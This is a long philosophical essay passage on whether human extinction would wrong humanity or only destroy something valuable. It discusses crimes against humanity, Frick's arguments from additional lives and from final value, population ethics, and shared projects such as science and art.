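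The second premise is plausible if humanity is a continuing community, though it may matter how much the community changes. Jeff McMahan has argued that how much a being loses by dying depends partly on how strongly its present mind is connected to the mind it would have had later. He thinks a newborn loses less by dying than a ten-year-old, even though it loses more years. Humanity today may be only weakly connected to humanity a million years from now, in which case the most distant good futures would count for less.

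Whether the third premise is true depends on how the future would go. If human beings were headed for a permanent tyranny in which everyone was miserable, extinction might not deprive anyone of anything good. Likewise, Anna's early death would be bad for her only if the years she missed would have been good.

The comparison fails at the fourth premise. Suppose a theatre burns down after thirty years and would otherwise have stood for another fifty. The fire prevents fifty years of wonderful performances, which would have been good for the audiences and actors but not for the theatre. Similarly, humanity's future might contain billions of happy lives, but it doesn't follow that anything in that future would be good for humanity as well as for the people living those lives.

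Happy lives don't seem to make up a good for humanity in the way that happy days would have made up Anna's good over her next fifty years. Anna would have been present on each of those days and felt the happiness herself, but humanity doesn't feel its members' happiness. Collins thinks a university can borrow its employees' feelings, but even this view would require humanity to have roles and a point of view, which it lacks. And if every happy life were good for humanity itself, a couple who decided not to have a child would be making humanity slightly worse off, yet few people would think they owed humanity an explanation.

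Achievements may seem more promising because they can make a life better even if the person feels nothing. If Anna would have finished a great novel at 50, she lost that as well as fifty years of happiness. Humanity seems to have achievements too, such as eradicating smallpox, which the World Health Organization announced in 1980. But the novel would have been Anna's achievement because she was trying to write it. Doctors, governments and villagers tried to eradicate smallpox, and if humanity as a whole wasn't trying to do anything, it is hard to see how their success made things go better for humanity itself.

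The deprivation account therefore explains how ending could be bad for something that already has a welfare, but it doesn't show that humanity has one. If someone could show that it does, humanity's objection to extinction would be very hard to answer under Scanlon's theory. The theory doesn't let people add their complaints together, but humanity would be a single claimant whose loss was far greater than any person's.

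### Crimes against humanity

Lawyers have talked for decades as if humanity could be a victim. The phrase "crimes against humanity" became prominent after the Second World War, when the Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg. International law had forbidden atrocities against foreign populations but not against a government's own subjects. *Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law* (Renzo 2012) explains that the Allies introduced the new category to fill that gap.

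The Rome Statute of 1998, which established the International Criminal Court, classes acts such as murder, enslavement, torture and rape as crimes against humanity when someone knowingly commits them as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. National courts normally have sole authority over a murder, but other courts may try one that is part of such an attack.

A crime against humanity can be understood as an attack on humankind, which harms everyone to some degree, or as an attack on each victim's quality of being human, such as a violation of her dignity. Only the first reading makes humanity a victim, and even then "humankind" might just mean all individual people.

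Macleod (2010), in *Towards a Philosophical Account of Crimes Against Humanity*, defends the stronger idea that crimes against humanity harm humanity as a single entity. He argues that a good theory must show how these crimes differ in kind from lesser ones, and that only one of the two readings of "humanity" can do so. Santilli (2011), in *Ontological Crimes Against Humanity*, quotes him as calling this entity a "grand-être", or great being, and saying that a crime damages it by seriously violating its interests.

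That presupposes that there are interests to violate, which Feinberg denied. Macleod also recommends regarding humanity as one entity, but a view's usefulness doesn't make it true. A family might find it useful to regard its house as a member of the family, but the house still wouldn't have interests.

Judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used similar language in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who took part in the massacre of Bosnian Muslims near Srebrenica in July 1995. Santilli reports that they called "the concept of humanity as a victim" the essential feature of crimes against humanity. They added that the rules against such crimes concern how the perpetrator behaves toward all of humankind as well as toward the immediate victim.

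The later history of the case casts doubt on how far we can rely on this language. After an appeal, Erdemović pleaded guilty instead to a war crime for shooting the same men, and the prosecutors dropped the charge of a crime against humanity. If humanity had been a victim in addition to those men, it presumably remained one after the charge changed, but the prosecutors did not need its consent to drop the original charge.

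### Whether these crimes harm everyone

Larry May, an American philosopher, tried to explain the harm to humanity in *Crimes Against Humanity* (2005). He thought an international court can step in only if the state has failed to protect its people's physical security or their means of staying alive, and the crime harms humanity. He called the second condition the International Harm Principle. In his view, a crime harms humanity when the perpetrators choose victims for belonging to a group, such as an ethnic minority, or when a state or state-like body is behind it. May compared humanity to a club, which has an interest in its members' safety because harm to them could damage its reputation or even threaten its existence.

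Humanity has no reputation to lose, except perhaps among its own members, and a massacre of a few thousand people doesn't threaten its existence. May also appealed to everyone's interest in security, since violence against a group may spread across borders. But as Santilli points out, governments find it easy to ignore atrocities in remote places because those atrocities don't threaten them.

Renzo (2010), in *A Criticism of the International Harm Principle*, added that May's account of the harm doesn't fit his account of the crimes. If the harm is a danger to international peace, crimes that have nothing to do with the victims' group can cause it too. Renzo thought the mistake was to look for a harm to humanity at all, and suggested basing international criminal law on accountability instead.

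Luban (2004) offers an alternative in *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* that doesn't depend on humanity having a welfare. He takes "humanity" to refer to our nature as political animals. We can't live without political organisation, so we are always at risk of it turning against us. When a government uses its power to murder the people it should protect, it attacks this part of their nature. Luban also thinks that all humankind shares an interest in repressing such crimes, but each of us seems to have this interest as someone who must live under some government.

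Renzo finds this convincing as an account of current law, but he thinks the law is too narrow. He argues that anyone who commits certain violations of basic human rights denies that the victim is a human being, by treating her as if she lacked the protections that all human beings have. A torturer can do this in a single act that isn't part of a wider attack. Renzo thinks such an act should count as a crime against humanity, and that its victim is the person tortured.

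### Postericide and the rights of humankind

The Rome Statute does not include a crime of endangering humanity's existence. McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes adding one called postericide, which would consist of intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity." She means conduct that creates or worsens a process that could kill everyone if it continued.

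In one of McKinnon's examples, the world has warmed by four degrees when a fossil fuel company begins spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The company later collapses in a financial crash, the spraying stops, and total warming quickly rises to seven degrees or more. McKinnon doesn't claim that everyone involved would be guilty. International criminal courts try only individuals, so the company itself could not stand trial, and prosecutors would have to show which people were responsible for what it did.

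Postericide would be a crime of endangerment, like drunk driving, which is illegal even when the driver hits no one. This matters because if prosecutors had to wait for extinction, nobody would be left to hold a trial.

McKinnon bases the crime of postericide on people's security, by which she means reliable access, now and in the future, to what they need to live. She does not say that postericide wrongs humanity, and she says that the law would not aim to prevent extinction as such. Her definition, taken literally, might cover a plan to give everyone Glover's drug, but her justification wouldn't easily support prosecuting the planners, since the drug leaves everyone safe and well for as long as they live.

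McKinnon also notices that May's theory has the odd consequence that persecuting one ethnic group would count as harming humanity, but postericide apparently wouldn't. This is because someone who endangers every human being doesn't select his victims for belonging to a smaller group. She takes this as a reason to drop the idea of harm to humanity. She cites Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, who wrote that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims but that this is not the same as harming humanity itself.

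The 2015 Universal Declaration of the Rights of Humankind comes closer to giving humanity claims of its own. President François Hollande of France commissioned it before that year's climate conference in Paris, and a group led by Corinne Lepage, a lawyer and former environment minister, drafted it. The declaration lists rights of humankind, including rights to peace, a healthy environment and a free choice of its destiny, and gives present generations the duty to respect them. It also includes a principle that humankind should continue to exist. It is not a treaty and does not legally bind governments.

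Peace and clean air are good for people, so rights to them make sense even if humanity has no welfare. The right to choose a destiny is more puzzling. If the living exercise it on humankind's behalf, they could apparently choose Glover's drug. The principle of continued existence seems to forbid that choice, but it leaves open whether breaking it would wrong humankind or only destroy something valuable.

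### What a court needs a victim for

Altman and Wellman think May and others appeal to harm to humanity because international courts need a reason to interfere in a country's internal affairs, and a harm that crosses borders seems to provide one. But they don't think such a harm is necessary to justify intervention. Outsiders may step in when parents abuse a child, without having to show that the abuse also injured the neighbours. Similarly, a court may step in when a state violates its citizens' basic rights on a large scale.

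Ordinary criminal courts also use language that nobody takes literally. In England the King brings criminal prosecutions, and in some American states the People do, but this doesn't make either of them the victim. On the legal philosopher Antony Duff's view, which McKinnon discusses, a burglar has to answer to his fellow citizens because burglary is a wrong that concerns all of them, though the person he wronged is still the householder.

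This distinction explains much of the appeal of the phrase "crimes against humanity". *Philosophy and International Law* (2020) describes two justifications for prosecuting these crimes internationally. One is that they endanger all human beings. The other is that a global community exists, or is emerging, to which the perpetrators must answer. If such a community exists, its members can hold a torturer to account in a country they have never visited, even if he tortured neither them nor humanity.

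A better test of whether the law treats humanity as a victim is whether it tries to make amends to humanity. In 2017 the International Criminal Court came close to doing so, though in a case about a war crime. Ahmad al-Mahdi had directed attacks on ancient mausoleums in Timbuktu. The judges held him liable for 2.7 million euros in reparations, mainly for the people of the city. They also awarded one symbolic euro to the international community, which UNESCO was to receive on its behalf.

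A symbolic payment can acknowledge a real wrong, so this one is some evidence that the whole world can be a victim. But many people around the world care about ancient buildings, and the judges could have been acknowledging those people's losses. Legal usage seems to be good evidence that people everywhere may hold certain wrongdoers to account. It is weak evidence that humanity has a claim of its own, because courts have practical reasons to speak of humanity as a victim whether or not it is one.

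Legislators could still give humanity a legal right to continue existing and appoint someone to defend that right in court. On Feinberg's view, that person could represent humanity, as a trustee represents a dog, only if humanity had interests. Otherwise, the job would be more like that of the Taj Mahal's custodians, who protect something precious but don't owe it their protection.

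## Humanity as something valuable rather than someone owed

The custodians of the Taj Mahal owe the building nothing, but they would act badly if they let it fall down. Perhaps people have a duty of this kind to preserve humanity. If so, Glover's last generation acts wrongly in taking the drug, even if it wrongs neither a person nor humanity itself.

The two explanations of such a duty in Frick's 2017 paper appeal to the happy lives of later people and to humanity's final value.

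### Additional lives

Frick calls the first explanation the Argument from Additional Lives. In outline, it is this:

1. If humanity survives, a great many more people will live, and most of their lives will be worth living.
2. Each additional life worth living makes the world better, other things being equal.
3. We have a moral reason to make the world better.
4. So we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

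The argument doesn't give anyone a claim to be born. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, defends a similar account of why extinction is bad. He thinks people who never exist lose nothing, but that a history without them contains less of whatever makes life worth living. An impartial observer could see the difference between a history with them and one without them, although nobody in either would have a complaint.

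The first premise is a prediction, and pessimists may reject it, but most of the philosophical dispute is about the second. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If a couple who could have had a happy child decide not to, few people think they have made the world worse. The intuition of neutrality is the more general principle that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. If this principle is true, the second premise is false, no matter how many people the future could hold.

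### Greedy neutrality

John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that the intuition is mistaken. The table illustrates his argument. Each number is one person's welfare over a whole life, and each column shows the same person in different worlds.

| World | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | never exists |
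| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose that adding a fourth person to A = (3, 2, 5) is neutral, meaning that the larger world is exactly as good as A. Then (3, 2, 5, 4) and (3, 2, 5, 2) are both exactly as good as A, and so exactly as good as each other. But these two worlds contain the same people and differ only in that the fourth person is better off in the first. The first is therefore better, so "neutral" can't mean "exactly as good".

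A defender of neutrality can say instead that the larger worlds are only roughly comparable with A. Parfit thought neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't exactly equal either, since one more good paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Similarly, a world with an extra person might be neither better nor worse than A, and this could remain true if her welfare were slightly higher or lower.

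Broome objects that this version makes neutrality "greedy". Compared with A, C = (3, 2, 4, 4) adds a person, which is supposed to be neutral, and lowers the third person from 5 to 4, which is bad. Together, these changes ought to be bad overall. But if adding a person makes two worlds only roughly comparable, C may be no worse than A, so the neutral addition can stop the loss from making C worse. Broome was particularly worried about climate change, which will kill many people and also affect how many are born. If changes in population can offset the deaths in this way, we may be unable to say that climate change is bad overall.

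Frick defends neutrality against this objection, and D = (3, 4, 4, 2) helps to show what a defence has to accept. Compared with A, the second person gains 2 and the third loses 1, so the original three are better off on the whole. Since adding the fourth person is supposed to be neutral, the reasoning that made C worse than A should make D better than A. But C and D each contain one person at 2, one at 3 and two at 4. If it doesn't matter who has which level, C and D are equally good, so C can't be worse than A while D is better. Someone who believes in both neutrality and impartiality therefore has to accept that the extra life stops the loss in C from making it worse than A, and the gain in D from making it better.

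This is less strange than it first appears. If we move from D to C, the second person loses 2 and the fourth gains 2. On Frick's broader view, a person's welfare gives us reasons only if she exists. Once the fourth person exists, her good life can therefore make up for other people's losses, even though it was never a reason to create her.

The position is consistent, but it commits its defenders to saying that some losses to existing people don't make the world worse if enough new people come into existence. It also means Frick has to find another reason to prevent extinction.

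### Wanting something to last

Frick's alternative is the Argument from Final Value:

1. Humanity has final value because of its capacities for such things as moral thought, art and science.
2. Anyone who responds appropriately to this value wants humanity to last, and is disposed to help ensure that it does.
3. So we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Frick compares humanity to great works of art, natural wonders and cultures. If someone claimed to love Venice but didn't care whether it sank, we would doubt that he loved it. Scheffler has also asked what it could mean for people to value things but, in general, see no reason to preserve them. However, Frick says that if our descendants' lives would not be worth living, this would presumably outweigh or cancel the reason to preserve humanity.

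The second premise draws heavily on the work of G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), Cohen defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. He had used the same pencil eraser since he became a lecturer, and he wouldn't have wanted to exchange it for a better one. He called this personal valuing, which depends on a thing's special relation to the person who values it. In particular valuing, by contrast, someone values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value in it. A person who has never been to Venice can value it in this way.

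Frick needs particular valuing, since he thinks that humanity's value gives everyone a reason to preserve it. In another respect he needs less than Cohen, who wanted to resist replacing good things with better ones, whereas Glover's drug would replace humanity with nothing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes Cohen's conservative bias as not absolute, so even someone who fully accepts it could allow that some replacements are worth making.

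The two arguments give different results in cases where the same number of people live equally good lives. Suppose 800 billion people will live in total. In one history they all live at the same time, spread over many planets with plenty of room, and nobody comes after them. In the other, they live in 80 successive generations of 10 billion people, which last about 2,000 years at 25 years per generation.

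The Argument from Additional Lives implies that neither history is better, since each contains 800 billion equally good lives, and that adding one happy person to the crowded history would make it the better one. The Argument from Final Value gives a reason to prefer the second history, because humanity lasts much longer in it. Mogensen thinks this fits what most people care about, which is that humanity should go on and on, not that its population should be as large as possible at any particular time.

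The longer history may appeal to us partly because people could achieve things in 2,000 years that a single crowded generation would have no time for. To test whether lasting longer is valuable in itself, we have to imagine that both histories contain equally great art and science. The longer one is then less obviously better, though many people would probably still choose it.

### Rhinoceroses, jazz and forests

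In *On becoming extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. Humanity will end eventually whatever anyone does, and it will always be true that human beings once existed.

Lenman argues that even if it is good that there are rhinoceroses, it doesn't follow that more would always be better, or that we should want every habitable valley to be full of them. Similarly, someone who loves jazz needn't want every bar in the city to play it. If having more of these things at one time isn't better, it is unclear why having them at more times should be.

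Frick answers that we can respond to a thing's final value in many ways, such as cherishing, protecting or savouring it, none of which commits us to wanting more instances of it. A conservationist can work hard to save the rhinoceros without wanting the largest possible herd. A jazz lover can be content with a few good clubs and still be dismayed to learn that nobody will play jazz after next year. On this view, space and time differ because valuing something includes wanting it to survive but doesn't require wanting it to be everywhere.

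People seem to value rhinoceroses from a position within time. In an example from *Rarity and Endangerment*, Maria admires a young rhinoceros called Tukul at the zoo. When the keeper tells her that Tukul is one of the last Javan rhinos, she decides that he is precious as well as wonderful. She is thinking about how few are left. If only the whole history of the world mattered, the millions of Javan rhinos that have presumably lived and died should count against his being rare. Her reaction suggests that Lenman's impersonal point of view leaves out much of what people mean when they call something precious. It doesn't refute him, since he could say that the impersonal point of view corrects her reaction.

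Finneron-Burns raises a different problem for Frick's answer in *'Humanity'*. We can value the Great Sphinx of Giza and want it to last without wanting any more sphinxes, because the same one can last for thousands of years. But human beings die, so if we respected their value and never created any more of them, there would soon be none left. So when Frick says that valuing something doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it, he can't be talking about individual humans, or his view would permit extinction. If he is talking about humanity, there is only one instance of it, and the question of whether to create more doesn't arise.

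Her comparison of humanity to a forest fits better, since keeping a forest going takes new trees but no new forests. It reveals an ambiguity in what Frick wrote but also suggests how to repair his argument. A forester has to plant some trees but doesn't have to plant them as densely as possible. Similarly, someone who wants the human community to continue has to want new people in each generation but doesn't have to think that each extra person makes the world better. This fits the preference for 80 generations of 10 billion over a single generation of 800 billion.

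The comparison also reveals a burden that doesn't arise with Frick's artworks. A forester can plant seedlings without imposing on the existing trees, but humanity can last only if people become parents. The fact that something is valuable doesn't yet tell us how much anyone has to do to keep it going.

### Whether the reason depends on attachment

Lenman doesn't think it foolish to hope that humanity will survive the next few centuries, but he thinks people's reasons for hoping so are local and personal. They want successors who will think about them and their work, as parents want to leave behind children they value. Handfield likewise argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial, and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons to prolong it, but he expects impartial reasons to favour hastening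 its end eventually.

Cohen's conservatism has met a similar response. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, proposes that people become attached to valuable things in their lives, and that breaking those attachments is painful. This gives us a reason to keep something that somebody is attached to rather than replace it with something new that nobody cares about yet. The proposal explains Cohen's feelings about his eraser very well.

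If the same explanation covers humanity, Frick's argument won't apply in the case where it is most needed. The people who take Glover's drug are no longer attached to humanity's future, or at least feel no pain at giving it up, so they no longer have a reason that consists in the pain of losing it.

But some valuable things seem worth preserving even when nobody is attached to them. Suppose builders break into a sealed tomb and find beautiful wall paintings that nobody has known about for 3,000 years. The tomb is in their way, and if they fill it with concrete, nobody else will ever find out. They would have a reason not to do it, and that reason doesn't seem to depend on anyone being attached to the paintings. Someone could reply that the paintings matter because people would enjoy them if they saw them, which would not be true of humanity after the drug. The example therefore supports Frick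 only if the paintings are worth saving for their own sake, as he thinks humanity is.

### Whether humanity deserves to last

Mogensen questions the first premise of the Argument from Final Value. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they were valuable in some respect. Human beings can reason and make music, but they are also capable of great evil and of indifference to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen suggests that Nozick may have meant that humanity no longer deserves the kind of concern we have for the Grand Canyon.

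Nozick's judgment seems too harsh to the victims, who also belonged to the species. It would be perverse to respond to an attempt to destroy a people by deciding that they too, as part of humanity, were no longer worth preserving. But a list of humanity's best qualities does not show that humanity is valuable on the whole.

Mogensen adds that conservatives have their own reason for doubt. If species and ecosystems also have final value, humanity is destroying many valuable things. Over the last 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as those in the five great mass extinctions. New species will evolve, as they did after the dinosaurs died out, but that doesn't satisfy someone who wants to keep the existing ones. A conservative can still hope that humanity will survive and stop this destruction. But if we couldn't save both humanity and these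 species and ecosystems, Cohen's attitude alone wouldn't determine which to save.

Greediness is also a problem for Frick. He defends the intuition of neutrality and appeals to a different value to explain why survival matters. But humanity can't survive without adding billions of people to the world. If one extra life can swallow up a gain, as in D, then billions of extra lives might swallow up the value of humanity's survival. Mogensen concludes that believers in neutrality can't easily show that survival would be better all things considered, even if humanity has final value and the future goes well.

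Frick might answer that his argument is about what we have reason to do, and that we can respond to humanity's value without first deciding which outcome is better. A librarian, for example, can rescue a manuscript from a fire without ranking complete histories of the universe. This answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the simple claim that the last generation makes the world worse, which was one of the most natural things to say about Glover's case.

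### Whether humanity's value adds anything to welfare

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that it is better to explain the badness of extinction solely by the welfare of the people who would have lived. He calls this the welfare aggregation view. On an additional value view, such as Frick's, there is a further reason to want humanity to continue. Fanciullo admits that such views are initially more attractive, but thinks their defenders can't explain how much the additional value weighs.

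He imagines a long series of futures. In the first, everyone's life is barely worth living, and he assumes that both kinds of view would prefer this to extinction. In each later future, one more life changes from slightly good to slightly bad. By the last, everyone's life is barely *not* worth living, which he expects both views to regard as worse than extinction.

For example, suppose 1,000 future people will each have a welfare of either +1 or −1. On the welfare aggregation view, extinction is better than survival if more than half of these lives are bad. With 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, total welfare is −2.

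Someone who believes humanity has final value could say that this value disappears whenever total welfare is negative. Fanciullo argues that it would then matter only when there are exactly 500 lives of each kind. In every other case, total welfare already determines whether survival is better than extinction, so a supposedly great value would only break ties.

Alternatively, the value might be large enough to outweigh some bad lives. If it were worth 100 on the same scale, survival would remain better until 450 lives were good and 550 were bad, and extinction would be better if one more life went bad. If it were worth only 20, that point would come at 490 good lives and 510 bad ones. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose 100, 20, or any other number.

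He considers whether it would help to call survival and extinction only roughly comparable in these cases, like Einstein and Bach. The future with 499 good lives could then be neither better nor worse than extinction. But survival presumably becomes definitely worse at some point before everyone's life is bad, and that point is just as hard to locate.

Fanciullo concedes that this doesn't prove additional value views false, since there may be a right answer that we can't discover, but he thinks it gives us a reason to be suspicious of them. That reason seems fairly weak, because anyone who cares about more than one thing will be unable to say exactly how much of one is worth how much of another. Nobody knows how many people's headaches burning a Rembrandt would have to cure to be worth it, but it doesn't follow that only headaches matter.

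His charge that humanity's value would only break ties also depends on comparing survival only with extinction. Da Silva's argument suggests a comparison in which humanity's value could matter much more. Da Silva thinks that if extinction is bad only because of lost welfare, large enough gains to the last generation can make up for it. Suppose humanity can continue for 80 generations, each with 10 billion people at a welfare of 10, for a total of 8 trillion. Alternatively, the first generation can take a drug that raises everyone's welfare to 900 but leaves them unable to have children, for a total of 9 trillion. If only total welfare matters, they should take the drug. Da Silva believes similar cases arise if we care about average welfare or human excellence.

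Now suppose that humanity's lasting for all 80 generations is worth 2 trillion, but only if total welfare is positive. Survival is then worth 10 trillion in total, and it is better to refuse the drug. So a value can be decisive even if it exists only when life goes well. The figure of 2 trillion is as arbitrary as Fanciullo says, but anyone who thinks the last generation should refuse the drug, however happy it would make them, has some reason to believe in a value of this kind.

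Da Silva objects more generally to the idea that extinction is bad in itself. He argues that it would clearly be better for humanity to end now than to continue for a million years with lives not worth living, and that non-existence has no features that could make it bad. Frick can accept both points. He holds that humanity's existence is valuable and that this value can be outweighed, so he doesn't need to claim that non-existence is itself bad.

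### Jonas and the idea of Man

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended a much stronger duty in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Earlier moral philosophers could take for granted that there would always be people. Jonas thought that modern technology had made humanity's survival a matter of choice, and that ethics therefore needed a new first principle, that there must be human beings.

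He based this principle on the idea of Man, by which he meant what it is to be a human being. He thought we are answerable to this idea, and claimed that it requires there to be actual human beings who embody it. He didn't appeal to the rights of future people, because he too denied that anyone has a right to be brought into existence.

Jonas valued human beings most for their ability to take responsibility. As far as anyone knows, responsibility would disappear if humanity did. He inferred that our first responsibility is to ensure that responsibility continues to exist.

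This inference is doubtful. People can't keep promises unless they make them, but it doesn't follow that we have a duty to make more promises so that there will be some to keep. Jonas knew he needed a deeper foundation and looked for it in nature. He argued that living things have purposes, that it is good in itself for the world to contain purposes, and that this good creates obligations for any being able to recognise it. Many readers will find these claims harder to believe than the conclusion they are meant to support. Frick assumes less, since he begins with an attitude people already have toward things they value.

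Jonas does deal firmly with contentment. He worried about a future in which people had become comfortable and had lost the capacity for responsibility without missing it. He thought their failure to complain would be the worst accusation against those who had made them that way. He would presumably say something similar about people whom Glover's drug had made happy to be the last generation. He also held that we can discuss whether an individual has a right to commit suicide, but that humanity has no such right, however many people agree to it.

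### What a value cannot supply

One advantage of duties that nobody has a claim to is that nobody can waive them. If the last generation owed it to someone to preserve humanity, that person might release them. Nobody can release them from a duty to preserve something valuable, just as nobody can release the owner of the Van Gogh from a duty not to burn it.

If humanity is valuable but is not owed anything, its loss has no victim beyond the individual people harmed. If a few survivors regretted causing a catastrophe, they could apologise to the people they had hurt, but they could not make amends to anyone for the loss of humanity itself. They could only mourn it or, if it was still possible, rebuild it.

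This view also leaves no one with a complaint. A critic could tell the last generation that it was destroying something precious, but not that it was failing to give anyone their due. On Scanlon's theory, that criticism doesn't count at all toward what people owe to one another. And if Kumar is right about how people rank their duties, they may treat humanity's survival as something to protect once they have met everyone's claims.

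Something's value may also fail to support a constraint, a moral limit that holds even when breaking it would bring somewhat better results. If a fire threatens five Van Goghs and a museum guard can save them only by destroying a sixth, she should probably destroy it. But a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, because the patient, unlike the painting, has a claim against being killed.

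*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) considers whether things like paintings might have some protection of their own. Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A perfect copy of a medieval cathedral would lack the history that makes the original special, so we can prefer the original without a bias toward existing things. We may still seem to have a stronger reason to preserve historically important things than to produce new ones. But even a much stronger reason to preserve is compatible with the museum guard's destroying one painting to preserve five.

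There is only one humanity, so nobody can sacrifice it to save several others, but people can trade one risk to it for another. Suppose a government programme would add one percentage point to the risk of extinction this decade and remove three points from the risk in the next. If humanity's survival is something valuable, there is a strong case for the programme. If humanity had a claim not to be endangered, the net reduction in risk might not be enough to justify it. Similarly, a doctor who secretly gives you a dangerous drug wrongs you even if the drug makes you more likely to live to old age.

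The people alive this decade have claims against the extra risk, but these concern their own lives and projects. Jonas would add that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence, a rule that binds us even though no one has a claim that we follow it. It is unclear what the rule implies here, because a government that rejects the programme accepts the larger risk in the following decade.

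## Shared projects and possibilities, and what they may cost individuals

Someone who learned that humanity would end next year might mind most that nobody would ever find out whether there is life elsewhere. Astronomers have wondered about this for centuries, and most of the people who contribute to the answer will die before anyone has it. If they are working towards something good, that good seems to belong to them together. Happy lives are good for the people who live them and don't seem to add up to anything good for humanity, but perhaps a shared project can be good for humanity as a whole.

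### Goods that people can only have together

A sea wall protects everyone in a town or no one, which is why economists call it a public good. But its benefit still consists of benefits to individuals. If all your neighbours moved away, the wall would keep your house just as dry.

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990) that some goods can't be divided into individual shares. Suppose two sisters are the last speakers of a language and love telling each other jokes that don't work in any other. When one of them dies, the other isn't left with half of what they had, because she still knows the words but has nobody to share the jokes with. Taylor also thought it was a mistake to treat a language or culture as merely a tool for producing good experiences, since the jokes couldn't exist without the language.

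The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron described something similar in a 1987 essay on communal goods. One of his examples is the conviviality of a party. You can't explain its value to one guest without mentioning that the others are enjoying themselves too, and you can't divide it into shares for guests to enjoy separately. Waldron inferred that an individual can't have a right to such a good, since her interest in it can't be separated from everyone else's. He was more open to the idea that a group could have one.

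The guests at Waldron's party have to be there together to share its conviviality. People who live centuries apart don't share anything like that, since Shakespeare can't enjoy our laughter at his jokes. A language is a better comparison for what generations share, because its speakers don't all have to meet. It can last for a thousand years as a grandmother talks to her daughter, who talks to her own children. Scientists likewise learn from their teachers and train their students.

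It doesn't follow that all the generations share a single good. Each generation shares its language with those it overlaps with, but the first speakers never talk with the last. Glover's last generation could also keep enjoying its languages until only one person was left. So if that generation destroys a collective good, the good must include something still to come, such as the completion of a project.

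### Science, art and justice

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness. They care about science, the arts and moral progress, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They think extinction would be extremely bad because it would prevent the highest achievements in these areas, which are still to come.

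Hardly anyone will take part in those achievements, and Finneron-Burns uses herself as an example in *‘Humanity’*. Ord's "our potential" presumably includes her, but she was forty, expected to live about another forty-three years, and didn't think she would make a scientific discovery or perform at the Royal Opera House. Either the potential belongs to something other than the individuals who make up humanity, or "our" just means that some human beings will do these things.

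The ideal goods also give different kinds of reasons to continue. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) points out that science has a goal people can get closer to, the systematic understanding of nature. Art doesn't seem to have one. After visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said, "We have learned nothing in twelve thousand years." So we can want people to keep making art, but our reason can't be that they would eventually finish.

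Knutzen doesn't think justice is a reason to keep humanity going. Any people who exist should have fair institutions and enough to eat, but nobody needs to ensure that people exist so that they can have these things. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, counts the abolition of slavery among humanity's worthwhile projects, alongside art and science, and thinks such projects can give us a reason to continue. Both views seem partly right. Creating a just world would be an achievement, and it would be a pity if people never got the chance. But it would be perverse to have children so that there would still be injustices to overcome.

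### Whose business is unfinished

A few years before Parfit's book, Jonathan Bennett expressed a simpler version of the thought. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, denied that the happiness of merely possible people gives us a reason to create them. But he felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because human history had been exciting and some of its long endeavours weren't complete. He mentioned a possible duty to finish important business, but Knutzen reports that he ultimately regarded his attitude as a personal preference. If so, later people don't have to share it, and a generation that ended the story would disappoint Bennett without wronging him.

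Bruce Tonn, who works on long-term planning, derives limits on the risk of extinction in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009). He bases them on three obligations to future generations, which concern fairness, unfinished business and keeping options open. Every limit is 10⁻²⁰ or lower, and 10⁻²⁰ is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 66 times in a row. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next hundred years at about one in a million. If Tonn's limits cover a century, the risk from asteroids and comets alone is about a hundred trillion times too high, and no society could yet meet his standard, whatever it gave up.

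Finishing earlier generations' business can also conflict with keeping options open. Suppose that in 300 years nearly everyone has lost interest in physics and wants to devote their resources to music. They are less free than their ancestors were if they have to complete what earlier physicists began, but if they may drop it, it was never really their business to finish. Tonn's obligations are owed to future generations, so it is also unclear whom a generation would wrong by having no successors.

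Knutzen avoids this problem because he doesn't think anyone is owed the completion of the project. He imagines a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners contribute as much to winning as the last one, although they won't be there to celebrate. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team has moral standing of its own. Similarly, Knutzen thinks we can want humanity to understand nature without supposing that humanity is anything more than the people who do the work.

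One of Knutzen's reviewers asked whose business "humanity's business" is, since for much of history only privileged people in a few cultures did science, sometimes harming other people's projects. Knutzen answers that the phrase is just a convenient label for all worthwhile human business of the right kind. It can be bad that nobody completes a project even if the project isn't everyone's.

That answer is reasonable, but it makes the relay race a less helpful comparison. A runner who joins a team and then quits mid-race lets the others down. People are born into humanity without choosing to join, so it is hard to see how they let Newton down by leaving physics unfinished. They may owe something to forebears who made sacrifices, but Knutzen is sceptical of such debts and doesn't rely on them.

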